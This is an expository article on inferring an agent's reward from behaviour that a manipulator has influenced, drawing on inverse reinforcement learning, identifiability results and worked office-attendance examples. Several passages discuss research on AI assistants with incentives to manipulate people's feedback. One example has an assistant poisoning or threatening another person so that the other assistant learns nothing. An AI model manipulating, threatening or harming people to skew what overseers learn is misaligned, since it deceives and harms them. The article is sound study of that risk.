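# Inferring a target's reward from its observed policy when an adversary manipulates it

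## The target, the manipulator and the observer

Reward inference under manipulation is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour when someone else has influenced that behaviour. It belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. It is also closely related to the economic theory of revealed preference, which infers what people value from what they choose. The problem involves three parties. The target has preferences and acts. The manipulator changes the target's behaviour for its own ends. The observer tries to infer the target's preferences from the resulting behaviour.

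An employee can work at home or in the office, and left to herself she would work at home every day. Her manager wants a full office and gets her to come in. A recruiter from another firm wants to offer her a job on terms she would enjoy, but he can see only that she works in the office five days a week. If he assumes that she prefers the office, he will offer an office job to someone who would rather be at home. If he also knows how the manager got her to come in, he may be able to judge her preferences better. For example, if a small bonus was enough, she cannot mind the office very much.

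The question arose in work on AI assistants that learn their goals by watching the people they serve. Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, pointed out that one person's assistant may gain by manipulating a second person, because this changes how the second person behaves and therefore which goals that person's assistant learns.

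### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually model the target's situation as a Markov decision process. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields that use this model to infer preferences, one in econometrics and one in machine learning. The model has a set of states the target can be in, a set of actions, and transition probabilities p(s′|s, a), the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each pair of state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward that comes one step later count for γ times as much.

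A policy π is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Its value from a starting state s is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

V_π(s) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …], with s₀ = s.

An optimal policy has the highest value from every state. To find one, write V(s) for that highest value and Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. The two satisfy the Bellman equations:

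Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′), summed over s′, and V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions.

These equations have exactly one solution, and the optimal policy picks an action with the largest Q in each state.

The employee can be modelled with two states, rested and tired, and two actions, working at the office and working at home. The numbers are invented for illustration, with γ = 0.9. An office day gives her 1 more reward than a home day because she likes her colleagues, but the commute leaves her tired the next morning, and being tired lowers the reward of either action by 2.

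| Morning state | Action | Reward that day | Next morning | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | Home | 2 | Rested | 20 |
| Rested | Office | 3 | Tired | 19.2 |
| Tired | Home | 0 | Rested | 18 |
| Tired | Office | 1 | Tired | 17.2 |

If she starts rested, staying at home for ever is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 + … = 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. From a tired morning, one day at home brings her back to the rested state, so that morning is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. An office day therefore gains her 1 at once but reduces her later rewards by 0.9 × (20 − 18) = 1.8, a net loss of 0.8. Her natural policy, the one she follows if nobody manipulates her, is to work at home in both states. Anyone who compared only the daily rewards would wrongly conclude that she prefers the office.

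### Running the behavioural model backwards

The observer works in the opposite direction, from the policy to the reward function. For that he needs a behavioural model, which Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, define as a function f from reward functions to policies. Given a reward function R, the model predicts the policy f(R). Inverse reinforcement learning looks for reward functions that f maps to the observed policy. If the model is wrong, the inferred rewards may be wrong too, but we assume for now that the observer has the right one.

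Three models dominate the field. The simplest takes the target to act optimally. The second, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes and makes costly ones rarer:

π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)), summed over all actions a′.

The parameter β sets how sharply the target responds to differences in value. With β = 1, the employee works at home on 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 69 per cent, of days and goes to the office on the rest. In the third model, maximal causal entropy, the target maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. The resulting formula has the same form but a slightly different Q. Rawat and Rust point out that econometricians reach this model from a different assumption, that people always choose what is best for them but have passing reasons the observer cannot see.

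The target's mistakes help the observer infer how much better one option is than another. The logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities equals β times the difference between the two Q values, so a recruiter who knows β and sees the employee choose home 69 per cent of the time can calculate that home beats office by 0.8. If the employee always chose optimally, the recruiter would learn only that home is better.

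When a manipulator is at work, f still gives the target's natural policy, but the observer sees a different one. The induced policy is the policy the manipulator gets the target to follow, and the manipulation map m gives the policy the observer will see for each target. The observer now has to invert m instead of f. How much he can infer about the target's reward depends on whether m still varies with it, which is the subject of a theorem by Ward. Inverting f has its own limits, which are useful to know first because an account of manipulation can't be expected to remove them.

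### Ambiguity without a manipulator

If a target's reward is the same in every state, the target is indifferent between actions, and every policy is optimal for it, including the one the observer sees. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) notes that observing the same target in more environments does not help, because indifference fits those observations too. The paper therefore does not require an inference method to recognise an indifferent target. A method guaranteed to recognise one would have to misjudge some target with real preferences, because an indifferent target can behave in exactly the same way.

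The units of reward are a second source of ambiguity. Multiplying every reward by a positive number α multiplies the value of every policy by α, and adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every value. Neither change alters the ranking of policies. Amin and Singh compare the rescaling to counting in dollars or in cents, and treat rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states as the same preferences as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They regard this ambiguity as superficial, which seems right because it never affects what the target would do.

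A more serious ambiguity remains after the observer has fixed the units and ruled out indifference. Two reward functions with really different content can make the same policy optimal. Ng and Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, showed that the reward functions compatible with an optimal policy are the solutions of a set of linear inequalities. For the employee, write r_H and r_O for the rewards of home and office when she is rested, and t_H and t_O for the same when she is tired. Working at home every day is optimal exactly when

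1.9 r_H ≥ r_O + 0.9 t_H and 0.9 r_H + 0.1 t_H ≥ t_O.

Her true rewards (2, 3, 0, 1) satisfy both inequalities. So do (2, 0, 2, 0), the rewards of somebody who gets nothing out of the office and does not mind being tired. The compatible set consists of all the solutions, which are the reward functions that the observer's model maps to the policy he saw. This set is large because there are only two inequalities on four unknown numbers.

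Potential shaping is a systematic way of moving around in such a set. Choose any function Φ that gives a number, the potential, to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Along any path the added terms are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). All paths from the same starting state lose the same amount, so no policy gains on any other. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping of this kind preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are.

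If the employee's rested state has a potential of 20 and her tired state has a potential of 18, the shaped rewards are 0 for a home day and −0.8 for an office day, in both states. These rewards describe a different person, who doesn't mind being tired but dislikes the office. The two people behave identically in the present environment, including the 69 per cent.

They behave differently when the environment changes. Suppose the firm moves to the employee's street and office days stop tiring her. The real employee now goes in every day, since 3 is more than 2, but the person with the flat −0.8 still stays at home. This doesn't contradict the 1999 result, because the −0.8 includes the potential of waking up tired, which no longer follows an office day. If the observer kept a separate reward for "office, then rested", shaping would set it at 3 + 0.9 × 20 − 20 = 1, and the prediction would be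 right. But he has never seen an office day that left her rested, so his observations don't constrain that number.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this extra freedom S′-redistribution. It covers any change in the rewards for particular outcomes that leaves the expected reward of each action unchanged, and so allows any reward for outcomes with probability zero. They also define precisely how much a given kind of behaviour leaves open. Given a set T of transformations, each of which turns one reward function into another, f determines R up to T if two reward functions R₁ and R₂ lead to the same policy, f(R₁) = f(R₂), exactly when some transformation in T turns R₁ into R₂. The observer can then identify the reward from the policy, except for differences that the transformations in T produce.

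The answer depends on the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate prove that Boltzmann-rational and maximal-causal-entropy behaviour each determine R up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. (Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of potential shaping, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) everywhere.) Rescaling is not on this list because it changes the behaviour when β is known. For example, doubling all the employee's rewards raises her share of home days from 69 to 83 per cent. Neither potential shaping nor S′-redistribution changes the ranking of policies, so an observer with such data can learn the target's full ranking of policies within the same environment.

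Optimal behaviour is compatible with many more reward functions, including every one under which the same actions, and no others, are best. The observer learns which policies rank first but nothing about the order of the rest, except in special cases such as a single state with two actions. If the employee could also work in a café but always behaved optimally and never went there, the observer could not tell whether she prefers the café to the office. Occasional lapses would show it. The missing ranking matters when there is a manipulator, because the manipulator typically pushes the target into a policy other than its first choice, and the loss then depends on how low that policy ranks.

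All three models can fail in a new environment. Skalse and Abate show that if the transition probabilities differ at all from those in which the observer collected his data, he has no guarantee of predicting the optimal policy. A change of discount factor has the same effect in all but trivial environments. These are worst-case results, so some predictions may still be right, but the example of the employee and the relocated office shows that a bad case can look ordinary.

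Everything above assumes that the target discounts by a constant factor per step. People often seem to discount hyperbolically instead, with a weight such as 1/(1 + t) on a reward t steps away. Skalse and Abate give the example of a gym, where buying a membership has reward −1, exercising one step later has reward −16, and the benefits a step after that have reward 30. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the customer buys the membership. At the next step, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. An observer might suspect that a salesman manipulated her into buying, though nobody did. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of targets that discount hyperbolically generally does not contain enough information about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

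### What counts as manipulation

Ward defines a manipulation incentive as an incentive to influence the target's action that leaves the target with lower utility, where utility is the discounted sum of the rewards the target receives. If the target ends up better off, he calls it a cooperation incentive. Influence incentives are defined at an equilibrium, in which every player does as well as possible given what the others do. The manipulator has an influence incentive over the target's action if the action would have been different had the manipulator played some worse policy, however the other players had best responded. This definition covers both influence that is useful to the manipulator and influence that is a side effect of pursuing something else, and it doesn't require malice or secrecy.

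His own example has two people, each with an AI assistant. The assistants make two types of vaccine, which the people want in different proportions. Each person states a preference, and both assistants hear it before they start work. One assistant can then poison the other assistant's person, who gives no further feedback, so the victim's assistant, the observer in this game, has nothing to learn from. An earlier version of the definition, in Ward (2021), *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, did not include a loss, the requirement that separates manipulation from help. It required only that the manipulator could gain through the target's decision and could affect the target's reward in either direction.

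The definition works poorly for large audiences. In the comments on *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, a commenter objected that almost any message to a group lowers somebody's expected utility, so nearly all public communication would count as manipulation. The objection is much weaker when there is a single target, but the loss must still be measured against a baseline. The natural policy provides one, so the loss is how much less the target gets, by its own reward function, than it would have got if nobody had manipulated it.

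Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort existing definitions of manipulation by four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Ward's definition uses only incentives and harm. Many philosophers use covertness to tell manipulation from persuasion, since people generally know when somebody is trying to persuade them. Ward's definition instead distinguishes the two by how the target fares. If the manager uses true facts about the employee's career to convince her that the office would serve her better, and it does, he has cooperated with her. If she ends up worse off, he has manipulated her, even if he argued in the open. Harm is also a disputed criterion. Carroll and colleagues mention changes to the default on organ-donor forms, which exploit inertia but which many people consider beneficial.

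Honest incentives are a harder case. Suppose the manager pays the employee a bonus worth 1 for each office day. Her best policy is now to come in every day. Starting rested, that policy is worth 12 by her own rewards, and the bonus adds 10, for a total of 22. She had 20 before, so she gains, and by Ward's definition this is cooperation. If the manager instead fines her 1 for each home day, her best policy is still to come in every day, but she gets only 12, a loss of 8. The recruiter sees the same attendance in both cases. The bonus and the fine raise the same problem for inferring her preferences, because both lead her to follow a policy she would not have chosen without the manager. The study of manipulated behaviour therefore also has to cover payments, including those that leave the target better off.

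Deception is one means of manipulation, which Ward lists alongside threats, offers and exploitation. To deceive someone is to cause them to believe something false, and this doesn't always harm them. A friend who lies to get you to your surprise party deceives you but doesn't leave you worse off. An openly announced fine does leave you worse off, though it involves no deception.

### Routes to the target's behaviour

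What the observer can infer about the target's reward depends on which part of the target's situation the manipulator changed. A payment changes the rewards of some actions by amounts the observer may be able to find out. If the recruiter knows that the bonus is 1 and sees the employee come in, he can infer that a home day is worth at most 1 more to her than an office day, counting her later tiredness. If she had refused, he would know that it was worth at least 1 more. Either way, he gets a bound on the strength of her preference, which he could not have got by watching a perfectly optimal employee who was offered no bonus.

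The observer can do the same calculation for threats, with the penalty in place of the bonus. Ward notes that whether a target gives in to a threat provides information about its preferences. But with a threat, the observer also has to know what penalty the employee expected, which depends on whether she believed the manager. And a threat that works may leave no trace, since the manager never has to carry it out, whereas a bonus shows up on the payslip.

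A false belief changes what the target takes the transition probabilities to be. Say the manager assures the employee that a new train will get her home rested, and she believes him. She now comes in every day because she thinks an office day won't leave her tired the next morning. A recruiter who knows about the lie can infer her reward by using her beliefs in place of the actual probabilities. He then learns something her natural policy had hidden, that when rested she enjoys an office day at least as much as a home day. A recruiter who doesn't know about the lie will conclude that she hardly minds being tired. Econometricians usually avoid this problem by assuming that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this rational expectations and describe it as a strong assumption, and a successful lie violates it.

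When a target has to learn by trial and error which actions are good, the manipulator can show it a tampered reward signal. For example, the employee might follow an app that scores each day for well-being, and the firm might secretly add points to office days. Unlike a bonus, the points are worth nothing to her. At best, the observer can use her behaviour to recover the scores she saw. To recover the original scores, he also needs to know what the firm added, or at least how much it could have added.

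Finally, the manipulator may change the target's preferences themselves. After a year of team lunches, the employee may have come to like the office so much that she would go in unprompted. Her attendance then accurately reflects what she wants now, but the recruiter can infer at most her new reward function from it. To infer the old one, he needs records from before the lunches or a good account of how they changed her preferences. It is also hard to tell how much of the change the manager caused. As Carroll and colleagues stress, people's preferences change without manipulation, often for the better, so their initial preferences are a poor baseline. They point to attempts to estimate how a person's preferences would have shifted anyway. Which reward function the observer should infer depends on his purpose. A recruiter hiring today will want the new one, while somebody judging what the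 manager did to her will want both.

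## When the observed policy carries information about the reward

If a manager brings every employee into the office regardless of what they want, a recruiter who sees them there learns nothing about their preferences. Ward turned this idea into a theorem with two premises. The first is full control, which means the manipulator can get any target T to follow any policy, so the observer sees m(T), where m is the manipulation map. The second is invariance, which means m(T) stays the same when T changes. Under these premises, the observed policy gives no information about the target's reward function.

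Full control implies that the observer sees m(T). Invariance implies that m(T) does not depend on T, including T's reward function, so a difference in reward cannot produce a difference in the observed behaviour.

Ward derives a corollary by dropping the invariance assumption. If m varies with the target and the observer knows m, the observer can infer something about the reward from the observed policy. Ward suggests that m could vary, for example, because some targets may be easier than others to manipulate into a particular policy.

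The theorem and the corollary appear in an April 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, where Ward summarised a paper he was still working on. Neither is in the extended abstract that Ward published the same year with Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. Anyone can check the proof in a minute, so this omission is not a reason for caution, but the premises need more attention.

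The published abstract contains a case that nearly satisfies them. In its version of the vaccine game, the manipulating assistant threatens to destroy all the vaccines. The target values N₁ vaccines of type one and N₂ of type two at θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂, where θ, a number between 0 and 1, describes her preferences. Having no vaccines is worth 0 to her whatever θ is, and almost any stock of vaccines is worth more, so her best policy is to give in and provide no truthful feedback. This holds for practically every θ, so her own assistant cannot infer θ from her response.

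### Indifference, chance and control

Ward treats two descriptions of the invariance premise as equivalent: that the manipulator is "indifferent about the exact mapping", and that the map does not vary with the target. But the first describes the manipulator's preferences, and the second describes his behavior. If the manager doesn't care who works where, the easiest thing for him to do is leave everyone alone. Each employee then follows her natural policy, and the recruiter learns as much as he would have without a manager. A manager who badly wants a full office isn't indifferent, yet if he gets his way, the map is constant. The proof uses only invariance, so indifference is neither necessary nor sufficient for the conclusion.

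Skalse and Abate's treatment of ties makes the gap precise. When several policies are equally good for a target, they write G(R) for the set of those policies, and say that a behavioural model g implements G if g(R) is always in G(R). For a manipulator, we can similarly let G(T) be the set of policies he would be content to induce in target T. If he is indifferent, G(T) is the same set for every target, but m can still assign different members of it to different targets. An observer who knows only G has to allow for every map that selects from it, including the constant ones, so he can't count on learning anything. An observer who also knows how the manipulator breaks ties, for instance by choosing whichever policy is easiest to induce, knows m, and the corollary applies.

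The definition of invariance must also allow for chance. Suppose the manager draws lots to decide who works in the office and who works at home. Different employees now follow different policies, so m(T) is not constant. The recruiter still learns nothing about their preferences, because the draw did not depend on them. The reward is hidden whenever each policy has the same probability for every target, and a constant map is the special case in which one policy has probability 1.

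Full control is a stronger premise than the theorem needs. The proof uses it only to establish that the observer sees m(T), which is true by the definition of m. Control matters because without it the manipulator may be unable to achieve invariance. If nothing will bring a certain employee into the office, the manager cannot have everyone there, and a recruiter who sees her at home learns that she is one of the people he couldn't bring in. But the manager needs only one policy that he can induce in everybody, rather than the ability to induce every policy. Ward remarks that less information may be lost in practice because manipulators often lack full control, but adds that the mere possibility of manipulation can hide the reward from an observer who cannot tell whether it took place.

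Ward defines the map m on targets, and a target has other traits besides a reward function, such as an address, an age and a set of beliefs. Suppose that half the staff live far from the office and half live nearby. Of the distant employees, 80 per cent prefer to work at home, compared with 30 per cent of the nearby ones. The manager doesn't know anyone's preferences. He lets the distant employees work at home and brings the others into the office. Overall, 55 per cent of the staff prefer home, but 80 per cent of those the recruiter sees at home do, and 30 per cent of those he sees in the office. The recruiter therefore learns a good deal about their preferences, although the manager would have treated an employee the same way if her preferences had been different but her address the same.

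Ward's premise excludes this case because it requires m(T) to stay the same under any change in the target. Requiring m(T) to stay the same when only the reward changes would not be enough. The weakest condition that excludes it is that the policy the manipulator induces is statistically independent of the reward among the targets the observer might be looking at. A manager who sorted staff by the first letter of their surnames would probably meet this condition.

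### The compatible set

Suppose from now on that targets differ only in their reward functions, and write m(R) for the policy that a target with reward function R ends up following. An observer who sees the policy π can rule out every reward function for which m gives a different policy. What remains is the compatible set, defined as before but with m in place of the behavioural model:

C(π) = {R : m(R) = π}.

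The observer learns only that the reward is in this set. If he previously thought one member of the set twice as likely as another, he should still think so, because both would have produced the policy he saw.

The map sorts all reward functions into compatible sets that don't overlap, and the observation identifies one of these sets. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) uses such groupings to compare different kinds of data about rewards. Data from f are at least as informative as data from g if any two reward functions that produce the same data under f also produce the same data under g. Many pairs of data sources can't be ranked this way, because each distinguishes some reward functions that the other does not.

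More exactly, if m takes at least two values on the reward functions the observer considers possible, then any policy he sees rules out at least one of those functions. If m varies only among reward functions he had already excluded, he learns nothing, even though the invariance premise is false.

The corollary also requires the observer to know m, and this condition can't be dropped. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who sees a person's policy but doesn't know how rational the person is. It defines a planner as a function that turns the person's reward into a policy, and proves that for any reward function and any policy, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof uses the planner that returns the observed policy for every reward. This planner is the same function as a constant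 manipulation map, but it describes a person whose actions don't depend on her preferences. An observer who considers every map possible therefore can't rule out any reward function.

### Three employees under three maps

The numbers in this example are invented. As in the previous section, an office day leaves the employee tired the next morning, a home day leaves her rested, and γ = 0.9. A reward function lists her rewards for home and office when rested, then for home and office when tired. Ann is the employee from the previous section, who likes her colleagues but suffers from the commute. Beth gets nothing out of the office and doesn't mind being tired. Carol doesn't mind being tired either, and she enjoys the office. All three act optimally when no adversary interferes. "Alternate" means going to the office when rested and staying at home when tired.

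| Employee | Reward function | Natural policy | Constant map | Swapping map | Separating map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (2, 3, 0, 1) | Home | Office | Office | Alternate |
| Beth | (2, 0, 2, 0) | Home | Office | Office | Home |
| Carol | (0, 1, 0, 1) | Office | Office | Home | Office |
| Compatible sets | | {Ann, Beth}, {Carol} | {Ann, Beth, Carol} | {Ann, Beth}, {Carol} | {Ann}, {Beth}, {Carol} |

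A recruiter is equally likely to meet any of the three employees. Without a manager, he can recognise Carol but has to guess between Ann and Beth, so he identifies the employee two times out of three. Under the constant map, he is right one time in three, which is no better than guessing blindly.

A manager who uses the swapping map sends each employee to the place that employee would not have chosen. A recruiter who knows this can reverse what he sees and again get two out of three right, but if he takes the policies at face value, he is wrong about all three. Harm to the targets is therefore separate from loss of information. The swapping map makes all three employees worse off, yet a recruiter who knows about it can still learn everything their natural policies would have shown. Under the constant map he learns nothing, even though Carol is unharmed because she would have come in anyway.

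Under the separating map, the recruiter always identifies the employee correctly. The manager knows each person's tastes. He brings Ann in when she is rested, because she is good company then, and leaves the other two alone. This makes Ann worse off, since alternating is worth 3/(1 − 0.81), or about 15.8, to her if she starts rested, while staying at home would be worth 20. But the recruiter learns something about Ann and Beth that he could not have learned by watching them without the manipulation.

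### Full recovery, partial recovery and none

The observer can recover the reward function fully if m never gives two reward functions the same policy, so that every compatible set has a single member. There can't be more compatible sets than policies, which is a severe limit. With two states and two actions there are only four deterministic policies, so a map into those policies can separate at most four reward functions. Full recovery is therefore realistic only if the observer starts with a short list of candidate reward functions. Skalse and Abate show that shortening the list never makes the remaining rewards harder to tell apart and sometimes allows them to be separated completely. This helps only if the true reward is on the list.

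Usually it is enough to recover the reward up to harmless differences, and some researchers build this into the definition of identifiability. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), for instance, which deals with people's stated preferences between pieces of behaviour, counts a model of those preferences as identifiable if unlimited data would let an observer infer a reward function behaviourally equivalent to the true one. Under manipulation, the condition is that any two reward functions for which m gives the same policy differ only in ways that don't matter for the observer's purpose.

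Skalse and Abate identify exactly which differences between rewards are harmless for two common purposes. If the observer wants to know how the target ranks all policies, the harmless differences are potential shaping, S′-redistribution and rescaling, in any combination. If he wants to know only which policies are optimal, many more differences are harmless. One can choose any new value for each state and then set the rewards to fit those values. For an action that was optimal before, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state must equal the chosen value of the present state. For any other action, the sum must be less. Beth's rewards can be constructed from Ann's in this way, with a value of 20 for both states. A home day gives 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20, and an office day gives 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.

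Ann and Beth also pass the stricter test. Potential shaping turns Beth's rewards into 0 for a home day and −2 for an office day, which is 2.5 times Ann's 0 and −0.8. The two therefore rank all policies in the same order as long as office days are tiring. If the recruiter's firm has an equally tiring commute, he can offer them the same job, and he needs to know only their natural policy. If his office is next door to their homes, Ann will want to come in, as she did when her firm moved to her street, but Beth will not. The difference between their rewards then matters, and he can see it only with the separating map, not with the other columns in the table.

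Skalse and Abate prove that no fixed rule for choosing among the compatible rewards, such as always taking the simplest one, can help an observer meet the condition. If Ann and Beth follow the same policy, the rule gives the same answer for both, so if their rewards differ in a way that matters, the answer is wrong for at least one of them. Such a rule can still be right more often than not if it favours common rewards.

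The observer learns nothing about the reward if m is constant on the rewards he considers possible. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 to show how much harm such ignorance can do. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy for the target's reward function. Suppose rewards can take any values between −1 and 1 and the observer has to choose a policy on the target's behalf. Whatever he chooses, there is a reward function for which the regret is at least half of the largest regret that any choice could have produced.

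If R is a reward function with the largest possible gap between the best and worst policies, −R has the same gap but reverses every preference. The regret of the observer's policy is its distance from the best policy under R, and its distance from R's worst policy under −R. These two distances add up to the whole gap, so at least one of them is at least half of it. For example, the recruiter may have to fix a schedule for someone who values home days at 1 and office days at −1, or the other way round. If he schedules only home days or only office days, she may lose 2 a day compared with her best schedule. If he splits the days evenly, she loses 1 a day in either case, and he can't guarantee a smaller loss.

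### Maps that involve chance

Manipulation sometimes fails, and manipulators sometimes leave things to chance. The map then gives probabilities, and P(π|R) is the probability that a target with reward function R ends up following the policy π. If P(R) is the observer's degree of belief in R before he sees anything, Bayes' rule gives his belief afterwards:

P(R|π) = P(π|R) P(R) / Σ P(π|R′) P(R′), summed over all reward functions R′.

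Observing the policy π multiplies the odds of reward function R₁ over R₂ by P(π|R₁)/P(π|R₂). If the map from rewards to policies is deterministic, each of these probabilities is 0 or 1, so the observer rules out the rewards incompatible with π and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. If P(π|R) is the same for every R, the observer's beliefs do not change.

Suppose the manager tries to bring every employee into the office and succeeds with probability 0.8, whatever the employee's preferences. If he fails, the employee follows her natural policy. Carol comes in regardless. A recruiter who sees an employee in the office, and initially thinks she is equally likely to be Ann, Beth or Carol, should raise his probability for Carol from 1/3 to 1/(0.8 + 0.8 + 1), or about 0.38. Without the manager, the recruiter would have been certain it was Carol. If he sees the employee at home, he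 can rule out Carol and give Ann and Beth even odds, as he would have done without manipulation.

We can measure the loss in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. On average, the natural policies give the recruiter 0.92 bits about who the employee is. With a manager who succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the recruiter gets only 0.09 bits. So Ward is right that the loss is less extreme when control is incomplete, but a manipulator with fairly good control can still remove about nine tenths of the information.

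Now suppose that the manager succeeds with Ann 80 per cent of the time but with Beth only 40 per cent of the time, because Beth gets so little out of the office. An employee at home is Beth with probability 0.6/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.75, and an employee in the office is twice as likely to be Ann as Beth. The recruiter gets about 0.27 bits in total. This is much less than the natural policies would have given him, but part of it helps him tell Ann from Beth, which their natural policies would not.

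When chance is involved, one observation rarely settles what the target's reward is. An observer who sees the same target many times, with the manipulator trying afresh each time, can estimate the probability of each policy. He can never distinguish reward functions that produce the same distribution of policies. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* likewise calls a model unidentifiable when other candidate models predict the same distribution of observations. Even if the distribution of policies varies with the reward, a single observation can be worthless. Suppose the manager tosses a coin and sends the employee to the office every day if it lands heads. If it lands tails, he gets Ann to alternate and lets Beth stay at home. Seeing the employee in the office every day then leaves the odds between Ann and Beth unchanged, although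 either of the other policies would have distinguished them.

Beliefs about which rewards are common can make up for some ambiguity. Skalse and Abate describe an observer who has a set of likely reward functions that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. If the observations distinguish the members of the set from one another, and he always chooses a member over a reward function outside it, he is right with at least that probability. If only 5 employees in 100 were like Beth, a recruiter who saw the natural policies and never guessed that an employee was like Beth would be right about the other 95. All these calculations assume that the observer knows the map from rewards to policies. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if he is unsure of the map, P(π|R) is undefined until he assigns probabilities to the possible maps.

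### What the manipulator reacts to

In the example where the manager succeeded equally often with everyone, the odds between Ann and Beth did not change, because they have the same natural policy and the manager's behavior depended on nothing else about them. The same is true whenever the manipulator reacts only to the natural policy. If f(R) is the natural policy and h is the manipulator's response to it, then m(R) = h(f(R)). When f(R₁) = f(R₂), it follows that h(f(R₁)) = h(f(R₂)), so the manipulator cannot separate two rewards that have the same natural policy. Skalse and Abate state this as a general lemma: anything that can be computed from the natural policy inherits all of its ambiguity. The manipulator's response can lose information, as the constant map does, or preserve it, as the swapping map does. It preserves all of the information if it never sends two different natural policies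 to the same induced policy.

Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give the corresponding argument for maps that involve chance. They compare channels, which give the probability of each output for each input, and call one channel a garbling of another if it can be obtained by processing the other's output, with or without added noise. Here the input is the reward, and a manipulator who reacts only to the natural policy garbles the channel from reward to natural policy. An observer who saw the natural policy could apply h himself, including its random element, and then decide as he would have on seeing the manipulated policy. So he can do at least as well with the natural policy, whatever his decision problem and prior beliefs.

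The converse is harder to prove. The statistician David Blackwell showed that if one channel is at least as useful as another for every decision, then the second is a garbling of the first. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) lists several conditions equivalent to garbling, one of which concerns the spread of the observer's beliefs. In our example, under the natural policies, the recruiter's probability for Carol goes to 1 a third of the time and to 0 otherwise. With the manager who succeeds 80 per cent of the time, it goes to 0.38 in 87 per cent of cases and to 0 in the rest. The average is 1/3 in both cases, as it must be, but the manipulated policy usually leaves the probability close to where it started.

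The result does not depend on probabilities. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) traces it to a fact about minimisation that also applies to an observer who cares only about the worst case. Any way of turning the garbled observation into a decision is also available to an observer with the original, so the smallest loss he can achieve is no higher with the original.

The more the natural policies reveal about the reward, the less a manipulator can add by reacting to the reward itself. If the employees were Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, Ann would stay at home on 69 per cent of rested days, Beth on 88 per cent and Carol on 27 per cent. These differences would let a manager who had watched them for long enough produce the separating map without knowing anything else about them. The employees in the table act optimally, so the manager can separate Ann from Beth only by reacting to something that their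 natural policies do not reveal.

He might know their preferences, perhaps because they told him. He can also make the map depend on the reward without knowing the reward, by changing the choice that the target faces. Suppose he pays everyone a bonus worth 1 for each office day. Ann now comes in every day, as we saw in the previous section. Beth's rewards become (2, 1, 2, 1), so she still stays at home, and Carol comes in as before. The compatible sets are now {Ann, Carol} and {Beth}, whereas the natural policies gave {Ann, Beth} and {Carol}.

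Neither grouping is better for every purpose. The recruiter whose office is next door wants to offer an office job to Ann and Carol and a home job to Beth, and he can always choose the right offer from behaviour under the bonus. With only the natural policies, he would have to guess between Ann and Beth and would be right two times out of three. The recruiter with the tiring commute wants to offer a home job to Ann and Beth and an office job to Carol. He can always choose the right offer from the natural policies, but at best two times out of three from behaviour under the bonus.

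In the terms of Rauh and colleagues, who show that changing a channel's input can make the channel more useful, the bonus changes the input instead of the output. Their smallest example is a channel that always transmits one of two inputs correctly and gets the other wrong 10 per cent of the time. Swapping the inputs beforehand raises the expected utility of one decision from 1.4 to 1.45, because the errors then affect the input for which they do less damage. Changes to the input can't raise the channel's capacity, which is the most information it could carry with any mix of inputs. The bonus likewise gives the employees no new policies to choose from. It changes which employees come in and which stay at home, and that depends on how much each of them would need to be paid.

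## What it costs to induce a policy, and why targets differ

The inducement cost of a policy is the least that a manipulator must spend, in payments or in changes to the environment, to make a given target follow it. If R is the target's reward function and π is the policy the manipulator wants, we can define the cost as a minimum:

c(R, π) = the size of the smallest change after which π is the target's best policy by a margin of at least ε.

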